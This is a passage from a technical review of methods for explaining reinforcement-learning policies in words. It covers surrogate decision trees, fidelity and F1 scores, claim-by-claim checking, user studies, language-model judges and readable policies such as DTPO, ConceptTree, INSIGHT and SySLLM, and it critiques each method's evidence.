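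Terra and colleagues score the rules on 10,000 logged steps and then use them to control the simulator for ten episodes. Besides fidelity, they report an F1 score, which combines two measures for each action: *precision* (how often the policy chooses the action when the rules do) and *recall* (how often the rules choose the action when the policy does). The scores appear to be averages over the actions, so a rare action counts as much as a common one.

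| | Two levels | Five levels | Seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks: F1 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| All four tasks: conditions in the text | 14.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| All four tasks: conditions listed under several actions | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Mountain Car: fidelity | 87.9% | 91.6% | 89.0% |
| Mountain Car: F1 | 60.9 | 86.9 | 84.5 |
| Mountain Car: steps per episode | 139 | 138 | 175 |

Going from two levels to five made the text about a third longer and much more accurate. On Mountain Car, F1 rose by 26 points while fidelity rose by less than four, probably because of one rare action. Average recall with two levels was 62.7%, which would fit rules that reproduce two of the actions 94% of the time and never choose the third. The policy would then be using that third action in about 6% of states. Leaving it out barely slowed the car, which needed 139 steps with two levels and 138 with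 five. But the two-level text would have given a bad answer to a reader who asked when the car takes the third action.

Terra and colleagues also ran Hayes and Shah's older method on the same data with two levels per feature. It produced no explanation for Mountain Car or CartPole. Mountain Car has only four combinations of low and high position and velocity. If the policy pushes right at least once in each of the four, the shortest formula that covers all those states is "always", which contains no conditions. On Lunar Lander, both methods produced unusable descriptions. The older method's had about 57 conditions and matched the policy in 43% of states, while the newer method's had 24 and matched in 41%.

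Running the rules as the controller can reveal errors that don't show up in their average agreement with the policy. The CartPole rules matched the policy in about 73% of states, but their episodes lasted on average only 17% as long as the longest recorded episode. Terra and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in a few critical states.

### The antenna task

The industrial test used a simulated mobile network with seven base stations and 10,000 users. At each step, the policy tilts an antenna up or down by one degree or leaves it where it is. The reward weights coverage (a strong enough signal) at 0.6 and signal quality (low enough interference) at 0.4.

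| Text | Fidelity | F1 | Return of its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah's method, two levels | 72.0% | 60.2 | 10.5 |
| Clustering, two levels | 70.4% | 59.3 | 10.9 |
| Clustering, six levels | 78.9% | 69.5 | 9.9 |
| Clustering, six levels, thresholds tuned for F1 | 80.2% | 70.7 | 10.1 |
| Original policy | | | 11.1 |

The two-level rules, with an F1 of 59, earned a higher return than the six-level rules, with an F1 of 71. The two-level version is therefore probably the better choice for an operator who wants to replace the network with readable rules, and the six-level version for one who wants to know what the network does. The two-level rules gave slightly better coverage than the network but worse signal quality by the same amount, which an operator might find acceptable. However, Terra and colleagues give no margins of error for these returns, and gaps of less than one point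 could be partly chance.

### What the conversion leaves untested

The conversion uses the same list of names in both directions, so errors in the list cancel out. If someone has swapped the names of actions 0 and 2, the text will have "push right" for every left push, but the program will turn "push right" back into action 0, so fidelity, F1 and return stay the same. A badly chosen phrase for a threshold also goes undetected, because the program looks up the threshold without interpreting the phrase. A stricter test would have someone who hasn't seen the list write the rules from the text.

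The rules also contain information that is hard to get from the text. When the same condition appears under two actions, the program uses weights to settle the conflict. The text gives a percentage after each condition, but few readers would add these up across actions. Tuning for a better score can make the text more contradictory. On Mountain Car, adjusting the thresholds to maximise F1 raised it from 86.9 to 88.9, but the number of conditions listed under several actions rose from 1.9 to 3.5. Adjusting them to remove such conflicts cut the number to 0.9 and still raised F1 slightly, to 87.7. The second adjustment seems better for a text that people will read.

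The text also omits the program's fallback rule, which chooses an action when a state meets none of the conditions. With five levels, the rule applied to about 6% of the logged Mountain Car states, so the text doesn't cover them.

Terra and colleagues scored the explanations on the same log they used to write them. The ten test episodes also used the same random seeds as the first ten logged episodes, so they probably began in the same states. An explanation with 15 or 20 conditions is too short to record 10,000 separate steps, so the scores are unlikely to be far off, but new episodes would be a better test, especially after tuning.

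### Checking free prose claim by claim

The conversion works because the text has a fixed grammar and a threshold defines every level. A language model's prose has neither, so turning "the car eases off as it nears the flag" into a rule requires someone to decide what distance counts as near and whether "eases off" means no push or a push to the left. If the resulting rule scores badly, the fault could lie in the prose or in the translation. The phrase "to build momentum" can't become a rule because it doesn't link a state to an action.

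A better approach for prose is to split it into separate claims and check each against the evidence that bears on it. Suppose a language model describes the three-leaf Mountain Car tree like this: "The car pushes right whenever it is moving right. At the far left it always turns round and pushes right. It stops pushing just before the flag, and it backs up to build momentum." The first two counts below come from the invented test of 1,000 states used earlier, and the third is invented too:

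| Claim | In the tree? | In the policy? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes right when moving right | yes | 345 of 350 states | supported |
| Always pushes right at the far left | yes | 15 of 50 states when not moving right | error in the tree |
| Stops pushing just before the flag | no | 46 of 50 new queries | added by the writer, but usually true |
| Backs up to build momentum | no | needs an experiment | added by the writer |

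Checking each claim against both the tree and the policy shows where an error came from. The claim about the far left matches the tree, but the tree is wrong about the policy, so the engineer should refit the tree and leave the prompt alone. The tree doesn't support the claim about the flag, because it has no leaf for "no push". An engineer who checked only against the tree would have deleted that claim, although it is mostly true of the policy.

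Words such as "always" and "usually" determine how strict the check should be. One contrary state refutes a claim that says "always", but testing one that says "usually" requires counting how often it holds over a stated set of states. New queries are better than the log for this because the engineer can choose states the claim covers, including ones the car rarely visits. With 50 queries, the margin of error is still about 19 percentage points.

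Testing a claim about purpose requires changing the situation. If the car backs up to build momentum, it should stop backing up when it doesn't need momentum. The engineer could place it on the right slope with ample speed to reach the flag and see whether it still pushes left. If it does, the stated purpose is doubtful. If it doesn't, the result supports the claim, though other explanations would fit it too.

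In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) used experts to check explanations claim by claim. Their system describes an agent's episodes in words, step by step, without fitting a tree, and GPT-4 Turbo then summarises the whole policy. Experts watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. The researchers split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, counting partial matches as half. The experts supported 84% of the model's claims. They all rejected the claim that one agent frequently checks for walls, for example. The model's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points.

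The experts judged the claims from the videos and didn't query the policy, so they could mark a true claim about a rare behaviour as unsupported, or accept a false claim that looked right. The summary with the highest precision, 93%, was of an agent that picks its actions at random in a survival game. It describes the agent as having a poor survival strategy and attempting to craft tools without understanding what they require. This is a fair description of what happens on the screen, but it is wrong about why it happens, because the agent has no strategy.

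Admoni and colleagues also compare some claims with statistics, but the statistics don't always test the claim. For example, their evidence that an agent turns towards the nearest key or door is that it succeeds in 93% of episodes and finishes quickly. An agent that always went for the farther key might succeed nearly as often. Counting how often the agent turns towards the nearest key or door would test the claim directly.

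### Can readers predict the policy?

If an explanation has taught people something about a policy, they should be better at predicting what it does next. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 29 participants, mostly university students, and the simulated search-and-rescue agents. Participants watched an agent move, guessed its next action, read an explanation and guessed again. The explanations came from four sources:

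- a language model given the tree's decision path
- a language model given a sample of states and actions
- a template that listed the tests on the path
- a human expert

Participants predicted significantly better with the path-based explanations than with the sample-based ones, the template or no explanation. The reported odds ratios for these three comparisons are about 4, 14 and 18. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, an odds ratio of 4 means being right 80% of the time, and 18 means about 95%. The main text and the appendix assign the ratios to different comparisons, so it is unclear which gain was the smallest. The ratio of 4 is for no explanation in the main text but for the template in the appendix.

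The template did poorly even though its text was the most faithful to the tree, listing every test and adding nothing. People evidently couldn't predict the agent's next move from the list. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the path-based explanations and the expert's. But participants were right with one explanation and wrong with the other in only 16 cases, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

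Participants always guessed first without an explanation and then with one, so the second guess also benefited from a second look at the problem. This weakens the comparison with no explanation, but not the comparisons between kinds of explanation.

Participants' preferences did not always match how well the explanations helped them predict. They clearly preferred the path-based text to the template. They also preferred the expert's text to the path-based one, although the expert's text had not clearly helped them predict better. They showed no clear preference between the path-based and sample-based texts, even though the sample-based ones led to worse predictions. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but had still liked it as much or more, because it could be true of some other agent.

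Participants also marked statements they thought were false. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between these marks and the actual hallucinations, and concluded that people cannot reliably detect them. The data are too imprecise to support that conclusion. The odds ratio was 1.6, and its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 10, which includes both no ability at all and quite good detection. Still, the study gives no reason to rely on readers to find errors.

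Hallucinations had no significant effect on predictions either, possibly because the invented details had no bearing on the next move. For example, "The medic goes east to reach the victim in room (3, 1)" leads to the right prediction even if the medic is really going east to explore. Good predictions are therefore evidence that a text describes the policy's behaviour correctly, but only weak evidence that it gives the right reasons.

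Predictions have to be scored against the policy's actions. Qian and Zhao's study scored them against the tree's instead. Predictions are also a less independent test if the language model was trained to improve them.

### The CAPS study

Liu and colleagues tested CAPS, which draws a policy as a graph of labelled clusters, on 163 crowd workers. Each worker saw one picture of the car in Mountain Car and, in most cases, one of three graphs of the policy, made by CAPS or by earlier methods from Topin and Veloso and from Zahavy and colleagues. The worker first picked the node of the graph that matched the picture, was told the correct node, and then picked the car's next action.

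| Graph shown | Workers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | | 3% | |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports that users interpreted the policy correctly 80% of the time with CAPS and 10% of the time with the next best method. Those figures match the results for the 20 workers in each group who took the longest. Across all workers, the figures are 70% and 16%, still a very large difference.

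The cause of the difference is less clear. The graphs from the earlier methods had no verbal labels, so workers had to match a picture of a car to an unlabelled node or to a node with images. CAPS might have done better because of its clusters, its words, or both. Putting the same kind of labels on all three graphs would have separated the two effects.

The 3% for workers without a graph is also strange, because random guessing among three actions would give about 33%. Presumably most people expected the car to push towards the flag, and the researchers had chosen three pictures where it does something else. They picked Mountain Car because its policy is counter-intuitive. The study therefore shows that a graph can correct a mistaken expectation, but the gain would probably be smaller for a policy that behaves as people expect.

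Once workers knew the correct node, they could answer the second question by reading the arrows leaving it. This tests whether people can use the graph. Liu and colleagues separately measured the graph's fidelity, or how accurately it represents the policy.

In a second study, students said how confident they were about the agent before and after using the graph and posing "what if" questions. According to the abstract, 68.2% became more confident. In the detailed Mountain Car results, confidence rose for 21 of 44 students, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 15. In a simpler grid task, it rose for 15 of 51 and fell for 10.

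Confidence is a poor measure of whether people answer correctly. In the grid task, ten of the 11 students who began at the two lowest of four confidence levels correctly estimated how many steps the agent would need, compared with about 55% of the 31 who began at the highest. In a study of 192 people by Admoni and colleagues, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to videos of selected moments. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent, those with text did not do significantly better than those with video, although they were more confident for one of the three agents.

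### Language models as judges

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have language models rate explanations. The usefulness of these ratings depends on what the model receives along with the explanation.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models compare ORCAID's rules with ordinary trees and with rules from Cubist. Each judge received a description of the task and the text of two surrogates, then scored each surrogate from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, giving a reason for each score. The researchers left out all performance figures so that the scores would reflect explainability. On seven of the nine tasks, every judge preferred ORCAID to the tree. On the other two, the judges were evenly split, and the tree's average score was slightly higher.

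The judges never saw the network or its actions, so they couldn't tell whether either surrogate described it accurately. Yet some of the questions depend on knowing this. On one, an explanation gets the top score for transparency if it captures all the details relevant to the agent's decision. Another is whether the explanation reveals biases in the agent's decision-making. Without access to the agent, a judge can only answer by how complete the explanation looks. If someone had reversed every action in ORCAID's rules, a judge might have noticed that the car would never reach the flag, but a subtler error would have left the scores unchanged.

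The results are therefore evidence about readability at most. The researchers hid the names of the methods, but their description lists ORCAID as Model A each time. This would have helped ORCAID if the judges tended to favour whichever model came first. Swapping the order for half of the comparisons would rule this out.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and its task was easier because it had access to the agent's true reasons. But its instructions for judging correctness allowed extra information that didn't contradict the stated facts, so an explanation with an invented purpose could be judged correct. The judge also ranked three explanations from best to worst, so the top-ranked one could still be wrong.

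Judges are less reliable when the reasons for a policy's actions are unknown, as the vote on Lunar Lander explanations in Belouadah and colleagues' study showed. It is probably safer to give a language model a smaller task. It could split an explanation into claims and write a query to test each one, while a program runs the queries on the policy and counts the results. The model could still misread a claim, but an engineer would see the query and could correct it.

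An engineer can also measure a judge's reliability by planting errors. For example, the engineer could take 100 explanations that have passed the checks, swap "left" and "right" in 50 of them, and count how many altered and unaltered texts the judge flags. If it flags 45 of the altered texts and five of the others, it is useful for finding swapped directions. That result wouldn't apply to invented purposes or wrong reasons, so the engineer would need to plant those errors and test them separately.

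### Which test detects which error

| Error | Rules scored on logs | Rules run in the simulator | Claims checked with new queries | Readers predict the policy's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong action in many states | yes | only if the return suffers | yes | usually |
| Wrong action in a few critical states | rarely | if an episode reaches them | if someone queries them | rarely |
| Swapped action names | no | no | only by watching what the action does | if they see the car move |
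| Wrong choice between two correlated features | no | no | if the queries separate the features | no |
| Invented purpose | no | no | partly, by changing the situation | no |

A language model judge can find any of these errors if its input contains the facts that contradict the explanation, but it can only guess without them.

It makes sense to start by scoring the rules against logs, which takes little more than a computer, and to discard texts that name the wrong action too often. Checks on names and reasons need a simulator or access to the network. An auditor who has only a log can't run these checks and should say in the report that the names and reasons are untested. Reader studies should come last, because they show whether people can use a text, which is possible even when the text is false.

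## Is a separate surrogate needed at all?

Much of the work of checking an explanation is finding where the tree's output differs from the network's. If the tree controls the car directly, there is no network to compare it with. Another way to avoid this comparison is to skip the tree and have a language model describe the policy's recorded behaviour.

An engineer can use any surrogate as the policy itself. If the three-leaf tree drives the car, the sentence from its edge leaf, which was wrong about the network in 70% of cases, is always right about the new controller. The reasons are right too, because a tree that tests the dashboard lamp does respond to the lamp. This is what Rudin wants from readable models. The wording can still be wrong, and the tree may control the car less well than the network did.

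### Training a tree without a network to copy

A tree copied from a network usually can't do a task that the network never learned. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained trees directly on rewards. Their method, DTPO, works like this:

1. Start with a single leaf that picks every action with equal probability.
2. Let the tree control the simulator for 10,000 steps.
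3. Estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. A neural network supplies the expectation, but only during training.
4. Set new target probabilities, higher for actions that did better than expected and lower for those that did worse.
5. Fit a new tree to these targets, and keep it only if it improves on the old one by the estimates from step 3.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 up to 1,500 times. Every ten rounds, test a copy in which each leaf always takes its most probable action. Return the best copy.

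In Mountain Car, a push to the right that worked out well could raise that action's target from 33% to 58%, and one that worked out badly could lower it to 16%. If pushing right tends to work when the car is moving right and fail when it is moving left, the new tree will split on velocity.

Training a neural network means making small changes to its weights that improve the result. This doesn't work for a tree, because its output jumps at each threshold. DTPO instead makes small changes to the target probabilities and builds a new tree each time. The new tree can lose anything missing from the latest 10,000 steps, so the method needs large batches and a fast simulator.

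Vos and Verwer compared trees of at most 16 leaves with two kinds of neural network on 17 tasks. VIPER's trees were copies of the deep Q-networks. These are some of the average returns:

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | Deep Q-network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Crossing a dangerous 3D grid | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Frozen Lake, 12 by 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
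| Pendulum | -207 | -628 | -154 | -149 |

On the 3D grid, the deep Q-network learned nothing useful and neither did the tree copied from it, while DTPO came close to the PPO network. On Pendulum, DTPO did far worse than everything else, including a copied tree of the same maximum size. A readable policy can therefore perform as well as a network or much worse, and an engineer has to train one to find out. All 17 tasks had meaningful features and discrete actions, and none used images.

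Even without a surrogate, turning the tree into text can go wrong. In Vos and Verwer's description of a small CartPole tree, the cart moves left if the pole leans left and is turning left, and moves right if the pole leans right and is turning right. Otherwise the cart keeps moving towards the side the pole is on. By this description, the cart always moves towards the side the pole leans to, whichever way the pole is turning. But the tree does test the direction of turning, and its two halves are only "almost equal". The difference must lie in the thresholds, which the description leaves out. A cart that followed the description literally would probably let the pole swing from side to side, because it would start to slow the pole only after the pole had passed upright.

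### Do learned concepts mean what their names say?

A robot with a camera has no ready-made features like "pole angle". *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by several of the SkillTree researchers, therefore trains the features as well. Its tree chooses a robot arm's next skill, such as "close the microwave", by testing named concepts such as "bread inside microwave".

A language model proposed the concepts for each task, and the researchers removed vague or redundant ones. GPT-5.1 then labeled recorded images yes or no for each concept. A small trainable layer on top of a fixed image network learned from these labels to give each concept a value between 0 and 1. An ordinary decision tree of at most seven levels then learned to pick the skill a human expert had specified. GPT-5.1 is not used once the robot is running.

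Wen and colleagues tested the system on four real kitchen tasks. They measured the completion rate, which is how far through a task the system gets before it first chooses a wrong skill. In these results, each method also had information from the previous step:

| Task | Tree over concepts | Linear formula over the same concepts | Vision-language model choosing directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting away fruit and snacks | 95% | 100% | 43% |
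| Heating bread | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Preparing a cola | 95% | 87% | 20% |
| Brewing coffee | 37% | 18% | 5% |

The tree did best on three of the four tasks, though it still did poorly on the coffee task, where results varied widely between training runs. The comparison doesn't show how much readability reduces performance, because the black-box baseline was a general-purpose model working from a task description. A neural network trained on the same demonstrations would be a fairer comparison.

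This tree itself chooses the skills, so its decision path gives the correct reasons in terms of concept values, but those values may not match their names. In one bread-heating episode, the bread was already in the microwave, but the value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578. The tree therefore took the "no" branch and chose to open the microwave. When the researchers set the value to 1, it correctly chose to close it. A template would have produced the sentence "The robot opens the microwave because the bread is not inside," which correctly identifies the test that decided the action but is wrong about where the bread was.

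The thresholds also differ between tests, so "yes" and "no" don't always mean the same thing. A value of 0.555 counts as "no" for the bread, but a test for an open cabinet door has a threshold of 0.29, so a value of 0.3 would count as "yes" there. Printing each value with its threshold would make this visible.

The training affects the meanings too. The researchers prompted GPT-5.1 to answer "no" whenever it was uncertain, so a "no" for the bread means that the image doesn't clearly show bread in the microwave. To save queries, they also labelled only the first of every 50 images and copied its labels to the rest, even though the scene could change in between.

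The concept values had to match GPT-5.1's answers and help predict the right skill. Giving skill prediction more weight raised the completion rate for coffee from 44% to 80%, with deeper trees than in the main test, but lowered it for cola from 90% to 75%. Wen and colleagues suspect that too much weight distorts the concepts in easier tasks. It might also distort them in the coffee task, since a value called "cup empty" could come to indicate that it is time to pour if that predicts the right skill better. Comparing each concept's values with people's labels for new images could test this.

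### Formulas instead of trees

*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses mathematical formulas as the readable policy. In its system, INSIGHT, a neural network finds the coordinates of objects in Atari frames. The formulas turn the coordinates from the last four frames into a score for each action, and a higher score makes the action more probable.

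INSIGHT is close to a surrogate method, because a second neural network plays the game during training and the formulas learn to imitate it. But the network and the formulas learn at the same time, and after training the formulas choose the actions. On nine Atari games, INSIGHT's average score was higher than a comparable neural network's in seven and slightly lower in two. In a driving simulator, it succeeded in 63% of episodes, compared with 49% for the network. In these tests, using readable formulas reduced performance slightly or not at all.

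The formulas are hard to read, though. The Pong policy has six, and one of them has about 20 terms, many of which multiply the positions of the two paddles. Luo and colleagues have GPT-4 explain the formulas, requiring it to base its conclusions on the mathematics and work in three steps: how each coordinate changes the scores, how the scores change the probabilities, and what follows for the agent's behaviour. Without these steps, GPT-4 wrote little more than that the policy was complex. To explain a single action, it also receives the coordinates and the gradient of the action's probability with respect to each.

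Readers can check some of the text against the numbers. GPT-4 wrote that one upward move in Pong depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball. In the published prompt for an upward move, the largest gradient for the opponent's position is 0.021 and the largest for the ball is 0.0013, which supports the claim for small changes in that state. The claim also fits Delfosse and colleagues' finding that Pong agents follow the opponent.

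Other parts of the text were wrong or doubtful. GPT-4 misjudged the movement of the agent's own paddle, possibly because the coordinates were unreliable. In the published prompt, the paddle's height is 1.0 in three frames and 0.0 in the fourth, as if it had crossed the screen in one step. GPT-4 also concluded that the agent is less likely to move up when its paddle is already moving up. Luo and colleagues note that one part of the formula supports this but that the effect of another part is hard to determine. An engineer could settle this by calculating the probability of moving up for many paddle movements.

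The prompt also includes a question about whether the action would earn a point, which can't be answered from the formulas because they don't predict what happens next. Luo and colleagues give examples of explanations but leave measuring their accuracy to future work.

### From behaviour straight to text

If the policy may not be replaced, a language model can describe it from a record of what it does. SySLLM, the system from Admoni and colleagues that experts judged claim by claim, does this. A captioning program first puts each observation and action into words, such as "The agent is facing a locked door" or "move forward". GPT-4 Turbo then reads the captions from 50 episodes and summarises the whole policy. If the record is too long, it summarises the record in parts and then combines those summaries.

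GPT-4 Turbo writes several versions of the summary, and the system converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages these lists and ranks the versions by their distance from the average. The middle-ranked version becomes the final summary, as a compromise between very general and very specific texts. The result is typical of what GPT-4 Turbo writes, but not necessarily true. If most versions share a wrong assumption about how agents usually behave, the final one probably will too.

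This method doesn't change the policy, so it doesn't reduce performance. Admoni and colleagues tested it on seven agents in small grid worlds and two in Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game. Agreement with the experts was high on average but varied considerably from expert to expert. For one agent, the summary included half of one expert's points and 92% of another's. The experts had followed the same writing guidelines as GPT-4 Turbo, which may have made the texts more alike.

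The user study started with 200 people, eight of whom failed checks for attention or speed. Of the rest, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to videos, though the summaries did not help them identify the agents significantly better. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, the average rating was 5.97, in favour of the text.

Some participants' comments suggest that they liked the summaries for seeming to explain the agent's behaviour. One had noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners and wrote, "The summary explains why." The earlier version of *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) quotes another who believed the text had revealed the "code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. But GPT-4 Turbo had received only captions of observations, actions and rewards. It could have found from these that the agent usually turns right at walls,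 but it had no access to the network that produced the turns. These participants apparently mistook a description of the agent's behaviour for an explanation of its causes.

### Rewarding explanations that predict the decision

A language model can also learn to explain a particular policy. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, train one as follows:

1. The explainer receives the situation, including earlier states and actions, but not the agent's decision. It writes an analysis of what the agent will do and why.
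2. Other language models act as readers. They receive the situation and the analysis and give each possible decision a probability.
3. The explainer earns more reward the more probable the actual decision becomes. Each sentence also earns a reward according to how much it changes that probability.

Hiding the decision stops the explainer from simply repeating it. But the readers' judgements are unreliable, so Yang and colleagues don't use them directly as rewards. They train a reward model, called a rectified flow, to generate similar judgements. Let z₁ be a reader's list of probabilities and z₀ a list of random numbers of the same length. The model learns the direction v that leads from one to the other:

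```
z_t = t × z₁ + (1 − t) × z₀,   with t between 0 and 1
error = average of ‖(z₁ − z₀) − v(t, z_t, situation, explanation)‖²
```

After training, the model starts from new random numbers and follows v from t = 0 to t = 1 to produce a new judgement. Different starting numbers give different judgements, much as different people would, and their average for the actual decision becomes the reward. The model learns only from cases where a reader chose the actual decision.

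Yang and colleagues present a theorem that this removes the language models' errors if the errors are random noise of a known size. The theorem doesn't seem to hold in a simple case. Suppose all people would give the same judgement and the language models' judgements scatter evenly around it. A flow that fits the language models perfectly will reproduce their scatter. Averaging the flow's outputs removes the scatter, but so would averaging the original judgements. Neither average helps if the language models all share a wrong assumption, for instance that a rescue agent always goes straight to the victims.

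The reward model improved the results, whatever the reason. In StarCraft battles, GPT-4o inferred the agent's decision from 76.4% of the explanations, compared with 64.0% when the readers' judgements served directly as rewards. When the researchers masked any explicit mention of the decision, the figure fell only to 74.3%. The evidence from people is strong, but it covers mathematics questions rather than the actions of a control policy. People predicted answers to these questions correctly 89.2% of the time with these explanations and 63.5% with the best alternative tested.

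This method in effect still uses a surrogate. The explainer and the reader together predict an action from a situation, as a tree does, and 76.4% is effectively their fidelity. But nobody can read this surrogate as they could a tree, because it consists of two language models.

It can also give the wrong reason for a correct prediction. If the dashboard lamp is always on when the car moves right, "The lamp is on, so the car will push right" earns as much reward as a sentence that gives velocity as the reason. A decision tree could also rely on the lamp instead of velocity, but an engineer could see which feature it tests.

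### Checking sentences without a readable model

An explanation written directly from the policy's behaviour can't contain errors from a surrogate tree, although the language model can still make its own.

Without a surrogate, the text can't be compared with something complete and exact. When the text describes a surrogate tree, a program can check whether every phrase corresponds to one of the tree's tests and whether any leaf has been left out. With SySLLM, an engineer can test a claim like "The agent avoids obstacles" on new episodes, but there is no list of the claims the summary should have made, so a rare and dangerous habit could be missing without anyone noticing. Vague words such as "near" are also harder to test, because no threshold defines them.

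The cause of a false claim is also harder to find. The captioner might have described the scene wrongly, the recorded episodes might have been unusual, or the language model might have invented the claim. Keeping the captions and having the model cite the episodes behind each claim would help separate these causes.

### Choosing a route

| Question | Readable policy | Surrogate tree | Text from behaviour |
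|---|---|---|---|
| Can the original policy stay in use? | no | yes | yes |
| What input does it suit? | named features, objects or concepts | named features or objects | anything a captioner can describe |
| What access does it need? | a simulator or demonstrations for training | logs, and preferably new queries | logs, and preferably new queries |
| What can one check a sentence against? | the policy's own tests or formulas | the tree, then the policy | recorded or new behaviour |

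A readable policy is the best choice when an engineer is allowed to replace the controller, the inputs have clear meanings and the loss of performance is acceptable. The antenna operator might be in this position, because simple rules achieved almost as much return as the network. When the inputs are images, the engineer also has to check that the concepts or coordinates are accurate.

If the network must be kept, for example because it performs much better than any tree, a surrogate suits an engineer looking for a fault. Each sentence of the explanation gives a specific condition to test on the network. An auditor with only a log can't run those tests.

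Text generated directly from an agent's behaviour suits readers who want a general impression and would lose little if a sentence were wrong, such as a spectator choosing which game-playing agent to watch. It may also be the only practical choice when the input is too complex for a small decision tree. But SySLLM's captioners relied on the simulator's description of each scene. A robot with a camera would need another model to write the captions, and that model could also make mistakes.

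When a wrong explanation could lead to an accident and the network can't be replaced, it may be better to explain a safety mechanism around the policy. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) does this for *shields*, programs that block actions whose calculated risk is too high. One small tree explains whether a situation is critical, and another explains which actions the shield allows there. In the paper's example, an obstacle is four metres ahead and the shield permits only braking, because the distance is less than five metres. An engineer can check this explanation against the shield's table of states and permitted actions. However, the shield needs a model of the environment to calculate the risks, and its trees explain only why it blocks an action, not why the network chose one of several permitted actions.
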